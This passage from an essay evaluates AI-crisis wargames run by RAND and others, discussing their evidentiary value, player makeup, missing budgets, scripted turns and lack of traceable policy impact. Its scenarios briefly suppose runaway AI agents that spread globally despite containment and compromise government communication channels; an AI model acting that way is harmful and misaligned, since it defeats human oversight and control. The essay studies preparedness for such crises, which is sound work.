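Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these weaknesses and would like other teams to design and run their own games. RAND has done this with Tsunami, a game that explores how states behave towards one another as AGI arrives (*Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami*, 2025). If designers who disagreed about the technology still saw the same behaviour in their games, the rules would be less likely to explain it.

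### What games are evidence of

A single game can reveal that an option is missing. If experienced officials want to call Beijing about a runaway AI and nobody knows which number to ring, that problem exists whether or not the crisis is likely. Players in Robot Insurgency asked for a back channel to Beijing, and one of the four groups noticed that the channel would have to be one the AI had not already compromised, a requirement that is easy to overlook.

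Games also show where authority is unclear. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games in which China exploits American anger about AI and job losses, then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The games suggested that state and local officials might have to respond first, without clear communication with federal agencies. In two runs of Robot Insurgency, players disagreed about whether the government should ask citizens to destroy dangerous machines. Some saw this as civil defence, while others feared that people would destroy equipment the country needed.

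No one knows how likely any of this is. Girven describes the aim as "not prediction but preparedness". Even if all six groups in Cyber Surprise had recommended sabotage, that would not show that a real government would always do so. The groups heard the same briefing, so any mistake in it reached all of them. RAND also made small changes to Robot Insurgency between runs, which can improve a game but makes the runs harder to compare.

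Few of the players would make the decisions in a real crisis. Of the 50 in Robot Insurgency, 17 were current or former government officials, and only seven of those had served as principals. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, and in one run nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. Some members of such a group are therefore recommending their own kind of work when the group says that the government needs more capacity to analyse AI. The European exercises are stronger in this respect, although officials playing cabinet ministers don't have to face voters or the company they shut down in the game.

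The players also had no budget. Robot Insurgency lists seven capabilities and five playbooks without costs, the same weakness as in the US Army's uncosted modernisation programme. If the players could afford only two of the seven capabilities, RAND would learn much more about their priorities from their choice.

Researchers also have to interpret what players said. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* covers 26 games, and researchers used an AI tool to combine the notes, then checked the result. Players in nearly every game warned that AGI could replace workers faster than retraining or unemployment benefits could help them. A summary would probably include a warning repeated that often, but it might leave out an objection that only one player raised, even though that could be the most valuable comment in a stress test.

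Researchers can get stronger evidence about behaviour by treating a game as an experiment. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes Tantalus, a game about deterring cyberattacks and one of a family of games designed to produce large datasets. Players choose an action before hearing their rivals' threats, which should help researchers see whether a threat changes anybody's mind. RAND could do something similar in its Robot Insurgency game by telling half the groups immediately who was responsible for the attack and comparing the two halves' advice. It already plans to let some future players trace the attack quickly. A comparison of only a few groups of each kind could detect only large differences, but RAND has run enough games to try this with more groups.

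### Testing readiness and testing a goal

These games mostly test whether a government is ready for a crisis. A government's readiness for runaway AI doesn't show whether the treaty it chose makes runaway AI more or less likely.

In RAND's format, no plan can really fail, because the second turn is written in advance. In Robot Insurgency, the AI agents spread around the world even if the players isolated every suspect data centre in the first turn. The controllers in Millennium Challenge 2002 overruled the players, but nobody needs to do that here, because the players' decisions can't change the story. There is also nobody playing China or the AI and looking for ways around the Americans' decisions.

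Intelligence Rising comes closest to red-teaming a goal for AI policy. When its teams agreed to slow down, others who stood to gain could secretly break the agreement, and often did. But players improvised these agreements, sometimes under pressure in the final turns, so their failure is only weak evidence against a treaty that lawyers and engineers worked on for years.

A game about Plan A could start from the published text. In an invented example, teams play the United States, China, Canada and Mongolia, and each receives private instructions about what its leaders want. In the first turn, the Chinese team learns that an American laboratory may have been breaking the agreement for several days. It must decide whether to destroy the American data centres in Mongolia, knowing that it will probably lose its own in Canada. Before play begins, the organisers write down what would count as a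 failure, such as the team reaching no decision in the time the laboratory would need to finish. The game would test Davidson's doubt that the victim would strike, and the Canadian team might raise objections that nobody else had considered. Because the players would not really be destroying their own economy, hesitation by some of them would be more informative than a unanimous decision to strike.

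Smith and colleagues at RAND have suggested a smaller step in the same direction, in which future players might receive finished playbooks and criticise them. That would make the AI games more like CNA's exercises, in which a city learns what is wrong with a particular draft.

### Whether any policy changed

Neither RAND's summaries nor the Intelligence Rising paper names a law, budget or official plan that changed because of a game. The games may still have had some influence, since officials rarely say where an idea came from. Someone who played in 2025 may also use the experience in a crisis years later.

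The best-documented changes of mind are those of the Intelligence Rising facilitators, who became much more worried that a race could lead to war. They also became more willing to accept China reaching advanced AI first, provided that an agreement protected Western countries' independence. They believe many players changed their views too, but base this on conversations during and just after the games. A separate study is meant to examine this more rigorously through surveys and interviews.

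The organisers could make the games' influence easier to trace. CNA's improvement plans give a city a list that somebody can check a year later. RAND's reports recommend many preparations, from emergency communications to agreed thresholds for a crisis, and could name an agency and a date for each. After the European exercises, for example, RAND could ask the three governments in July 2027 whether they had agreed on a threshold, and publish their answers.
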